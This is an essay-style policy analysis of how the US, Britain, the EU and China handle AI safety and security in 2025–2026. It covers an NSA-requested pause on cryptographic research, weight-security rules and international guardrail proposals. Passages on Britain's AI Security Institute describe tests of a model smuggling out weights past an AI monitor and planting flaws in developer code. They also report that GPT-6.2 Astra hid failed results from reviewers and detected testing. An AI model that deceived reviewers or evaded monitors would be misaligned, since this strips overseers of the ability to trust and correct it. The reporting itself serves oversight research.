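In the autumn the government went further and asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

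*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists earlier reports by The Information and the New York Times about pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters then reported, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's research had practically stopped in November. Two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

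Weak security at the companies helps explain the request. VandeHei writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. An agency that trusted the companies to keep their research secret would have had less reason to stop it. Better protection for weights and know-how might therefore let companies do more research. The competitiveness test can easily miss this advantage if it counts only the time that security takes up.

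The NSA was also considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial models might have to refuse to look for weaknesses, and the agency might get a "first look" at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments seldom require clearances for theoretical science. The clearance rule would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to control the export of strong encryption.

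The NSA replied to these reports in a statement of 8 December, which Lotz quotes. The agency denied slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, points out that it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptographic research. It could easily have answered that question without revealing any mathematics.

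Altman defended the government's right to decide, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and a special case. In a more guarded joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported these weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

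Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts also thought controls on research would harm national security. Some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their work and then forbid them to see it.

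A pause could make people safer if it gave them time to replace vulnerable encryption. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will presumably take longer. A pause that began in October would have to last about eight months to cover even those two companies. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that is roughly right for cryptography, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses well before the move is complete.

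The pause is more useful if China would otherwise have stolen the answers, or if its researchers did not know where to look. Their not knowing became less likely on 2 December, when the government announced that some important encryption was weaker than people had thought. The government could hardly have persuaded organisations to replace their encryption without saying why. Even a successful pause does little to protect messages that spies have already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

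Many safety advocates have asked for something like this for years. They want companies to tell the government about dangerous abilities early, stop work that creates too much risk and let officials examine models before release. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves of it.

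This is probably the best evidence so far for integration. The companies reportedly paused valuable research at an intelligence agency's request, and the pause at Anthropic had already lasted nearly two months. Under a strict competitiveness test, the government would need an extremely good reason to give up two months of a three-month lead, and it seems to have decided that it had one. The AI Safety Institute never had as much influence.

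But the NSA is a poor substitute for a safety regulator. Its job includes breaking other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so if it learned of a new weakness first, it would have a reason to keep the weakness secret and use it, while a safety regulator would usually want it fixed quickly. The reported pause also covered one ability that matters greatly to spies. The agency would be much less likely to ask a company to stop work on a model that gave patients bad advice.

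### Speed and the right to object

Companies had very different chances of challenging these decisions.

| Action | Legal basis | Who decided | Standard applied | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion | Two procurement laws | Hegseth | Risk that someone could manipulate the product | Two courts, which reached different results |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Lutnick | Unpublished | The government withdrew them before a court could rule |
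| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None stated | Unnamed officials | Unpublished | No formal order to challenge |
| Pause in cryptographic research | None stated | Reportedly the NSA | Unpublished | No formal order to challenge |

Informal actions were harder to contest than formal ones. Hegseth had to give written reasons, which Judge Lin reviewed and found weak. OpenAI received a request, and a company cannot easily sue over a request it has accepted. Even the formal route was slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's determination, about as long as an open-weight model takes to match a frontier one.

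Security powers still have the advantage of speed. Anthropic's models went offline less than seven hours after Lutnick's letter, and that speed could have mattered if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government believed. The shutdown worked only because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled, so people who want governments to be able to recall a dangerous model have a strong reason to support weight security, whatever they think about competition with China.

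Officials can make bad decisions just as quickly. Within four months, they penalised Anthropic for limits they considered too strict and then for safeguards they considered too weak. The two complaints are compatible, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use and the Commerce Department wanted more on everyone else's. But a developer that wants to avoid penalties learns mainly to find out what officials want, which may or may not make its models safer.

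Unpredictable powers could also discourage people from reporting problems. Developers lost a product after Amazon told the government about the jailbreak, and a line of research after the AI companies told it about the weaknesses in encryption. Companies may still report voluntarily, out of conscience or fear of the consequences of staying silent, but they will be more willing if they know how the government is likely to respond.

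The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Most of this would suit the June order. Officials could have acted on the Friday night, explained themselves to a judge the following week, and published a short account of the danger once Anthropic had dealt with it. The proposal would be harder to apply to cryptography, where disclosing the reason for a pause may show an enemy where to look. But judges sometimes examine classified evidence in closed hearings, and the NSA could at least be required to persuade one before a request to pause became a rule.

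## How Britain, the European Union and China draw the line

The American government has mostly restrained AI developers through security powers and informal requests. Britain, the European Union and China have combined safety and security in other ways, so comparing them helps show whether the American pattern is necessary. Britain renamed its safety institute a security institute but kept it working on loss of control. The EU put duties to guard model weights into a law about its single market. Chinese officials use one word for safety and security, and also apply it to political stability.

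### Britain's renamed institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, had both safety and security in its remit. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, days after Vance's speech in Paris. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with defence scientists. The institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

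Kyle also presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and he announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Ten days later, he told Parliament that democracies had to "maintain our leadership in AI" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Critics suspected that more than the name was changing. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a move from safety towards national security, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) replied that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That division of labour is reasonable in principle,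 but a scheme that supports ways of reducing bias can't replace a team that tests the leading models for bias before release.

In the same letter, Kyle wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute seems to have taken this seriously, since its research agenda, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, made alignment and control one of three priorities. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The list omits bias, but the last two areas cover more than attacks by an enemy.

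The team on autonomous systems studies loss of control. It uses fault trees, a method from nuclear power and aviation in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. Khlaaf and Myers West complained that AI developers had abandoned this kind of engineering, but a body with "security" in its name has now taken it up.

The team also built 50 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model does a legitimate job while trying to smuggle out a set of model weights without another AI noticing. The team planned further tests of whether a model could weaken the protection of weights by planting flaws in its developer's code, or break into the developer's systems and take them. Many of the defences against theft by an AI system are the same as those against theft by people. For example, a limit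 on outgoing data slows down a model and a spy equally.

Research on loss of control has almost certainly grown since the renaming. The government set up the Alignment Project, which will distribute up to £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably follow human values, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the institute reported on its tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The House of Lords Library quotes its finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". This work suggests that the institute is not abandoning the problem, though it doesn't show how many of its staff work on it.

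By November 2026 loss of control had become the institute's main public warning. On 29 November its directors told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain".

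The institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that someone was testing it. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, which rose to 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. This increase is worrying because developers increasingly rely on one AI to check another, and the extra information seems to have made the checker worse.

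A government can call its work security and still pay for research on dangers that involve no enemy. Britain may have done so because the institute had already hired people to study those dangers before it changed its name. A new agency staffed from the intelligence services might not have done this research. Britain did drop bias from the institute's work, as the Trump administration did at CAISI, so supporters of separation were right to worry about that subject.

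Britain also requires little of developers. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government still intends to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law. The British case is therefore consistent with the American finding that measures that require little of developers are the most likely to last.

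### A weight-security rule without an enemy

The EU's AI Act is a better test because it is binding. Its main purpose is to give companies one set of rules across the single market, and it excludes systems that governments use only for defence or national security. In July 2025 independent experts completed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers of models that can do many kinds of task should comply with the Act. Its stated overall aim is to improve "the functioning of the internal market" and promote trustworthy AI. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show in some other way that it complies, but any company that sells its models in the EU must obey the Act.

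The Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Each developer sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any others it should expect given its models' capabilities. It then chooses protections to match. ALLAI (2025) lists measures against unauthorised network access and insider threats, and specific protection for unreleased model weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the chapter also covers physical security.

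This comes closest to RAND's SL3, although the chapter doesn't require any particular level. The chapter leaves more room for argument about foreign states. A developer whose model could transform cyberwarfare ought to expect their interest, but it can still claim that nobody could stop them. Anthropic has a more immediate difficulty with insiders, because its own standard excludes sophisticated ones. It could argue that the standard covers all other insiders, and European officials would have to decide whether that was enough.

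The chapter also sensibly exempts developers from applying the security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. METR (2025) repeats this exemption in an example safety framework for companies. But the comparison may be hard to make, because a model can be worse than the best open-weight model at programming and better at virology.

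Under the chapter, protecting weights is one part of managing a model's risks. If a developer judges a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going further, whether the danger comes from a thief, a customer or the model itself. The European Commission's examples of risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, and threats to fundamental rights. METR's framework adds freedom of expression and the welfare of animals. Developers first judge which risks are acceptable. Officials can challenge them, but Khlaaf and Myers West could still object that companies are setting their own targets.

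The EU's case for requiring companies to secure model weights thus doesn't depend on a foreign threat or a technological lead. Europe probably found this easier because it had little lead to protect. Most of the companies that must comply are American, and European politicians lose fewer votes by antagonizing them than American politicians would. This shows that a government can justify such a rule without appealing to a threat or a lead, but it is weaker evidence that the United States would do so.

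Enforcement has also been slow. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order a recall until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That delay was part of the original plan. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, by up to 16 months. This was partly because technical standards weren't ready and partly to reduce costs for business. The proposal didn't postpone the security duties for advanced models. As in the United States, concern about competitiveness mostly affected rules against everyday harms.

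### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials don't have to choose between the names "AI safety institute" and "AI security institute". The word also covers much more than either English term usually does. In AI policy, it can mean protection against a malfunctioning model, a hacker who steals data, or a chatbot whose answers threaten social stability.

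This makes Chinese rules easy to misread. The review that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, for example, was an *anquan* assessment. China's rules on generative AI include political censorship, so the delay doesn't prove that China takes safety seriously, though an American who wants stricter regulation could cite it that way. A chatbot that reliably avoids forbidden subjects may still deceive its operators or help someone make a weapon. Counting the models each country tests before release would therefore be a poor way to judge which country is better protected from accidents.

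The broad meaning has the advantage that security officials can deal with a problem without proof that it involves a foreign enemy. But it also makes it easier for officials to use the security label for their own ends, as Wæver warned.

### Counting words in official texts

The best attempt to measure these differences is *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, by Ruiyi Guo of Beijing Foreign Studies University and Bodong Zhang of the Geneva Graduate Institute. They wanted to know which other words officials use when writing about safety, so they collected official texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

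Their program moves through each text one word at a time and looks at 15 words at once. It then works out whether two words share these windows more often than chance would predict. Let P(x) be the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) the share that contain both x and y. The score for the pair is:

log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

A score of 0 means two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose a text has 10,000 windows, and "safety" and "health" each appear in 100 of them. By chance, both would appear in about one window. If both appear in 50, the score is about 0.74.

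Guo and Zhang also linked the words into a network and looked for the most influential ones, meaning those connected to other well-connected words.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words most closely tied to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Approximate number of times the closest word appears | 83 | 1 | 9 |
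| Some of the most influential words | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. In their account, European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate before it goes on sale, American officials treat it as a system whose performance companies should improve, and Chinese officials treat it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct cooperation even between governments that sincerely wanted it, because they would not be regulating the same thing.

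The European result is fairly solid, although the AI Act's repetition of "health, safety and fundamental rights" must account for some of it. The American result is very weak. A word that appears once falls into 15 of the program's windows, and "robustness" and "reliability" fall into exactly 15 each. Each word therefore seems to appear only once in the American texts, close to "safety", which is enough to put both at the top of the list. "Harm" shares about ten times as many windows with "safety" as "robustness" does, but scores lower because it also appears in many other places. A reader could just as easily conclude that American officials think of safety as preventing harm.

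The Chinese result falls in between. "Stability" appears only about nine times, but nearly always near *anquan*, and "society" is often near it too. *Anquan* is so common in these texts that it appears near many words by chance, which lowers its scores, so the lower Chinese scores don't mean that the connection is weaker.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do, and that their data cover only a few years. They don't state how many documents they used. The only American document they name is Biden's revoked order, so the study is a poor guide to the Trump administration. It does support the modest claim that *anquan* ties technical problems to social order. The larger claim, that governments can't coordinate because they regulate different things, needs evidence from negotiations.

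### What governments could agree on

Burnham hopes to begin such negotiations in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
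- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. This seems clearly right, because those two countries have nearly all the frontier developers.

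After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement that included this.

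China's phrase is very close to Burnham's principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which is encouraging and suggests that Guo and Zhang are too pessimistic about finding a common object. But the phrase does not specify which humans. An engineer may take it to mean being able to switch off a model that misbehaves, while a Chinese official could take it to include the state's control over what a model tells the public. Beijing is unlikely to sign a statement that includes Burnham's call for "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future.

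Negotiators could avoid much of this by describing events instead of promising safety. For example, each country could agree to warn the others within three days if a model copied its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. That commitment would be easy to translate, and no government would have to accept another's idea of *anquan*. This approach works best for the second guardrail, on reporting incidents, and worst for the fourth, because governments disagree about who the bad actors are.

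The third guardrail conflicts with protecting models from theft. An outside expert who examines a model closely enough to find hidden dangers may also learn how to copy it, and neither the United States nor China would give the other's inspectors that chance. Each country could instead run the same tests on its own models and exchange the results, or let foreign testers send questions to a model without giving them access to its weights. Both methods are weaker than a full inspection, since a government could test one model and use another, but they would be a reasonable start for countries that now share almost nothing.

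In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before release and would explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify that countries follow them. The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, whose impression was that Trump thought only "beating China" mattered.

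These countries have few frontier developers of their own, but like the EU, they could require tests of any model sold in their markets. American and Chinese companies would then have to comply or leave. They would find it much harder to regulate a model that a company in San Francisco or Beijing used only for its own research.
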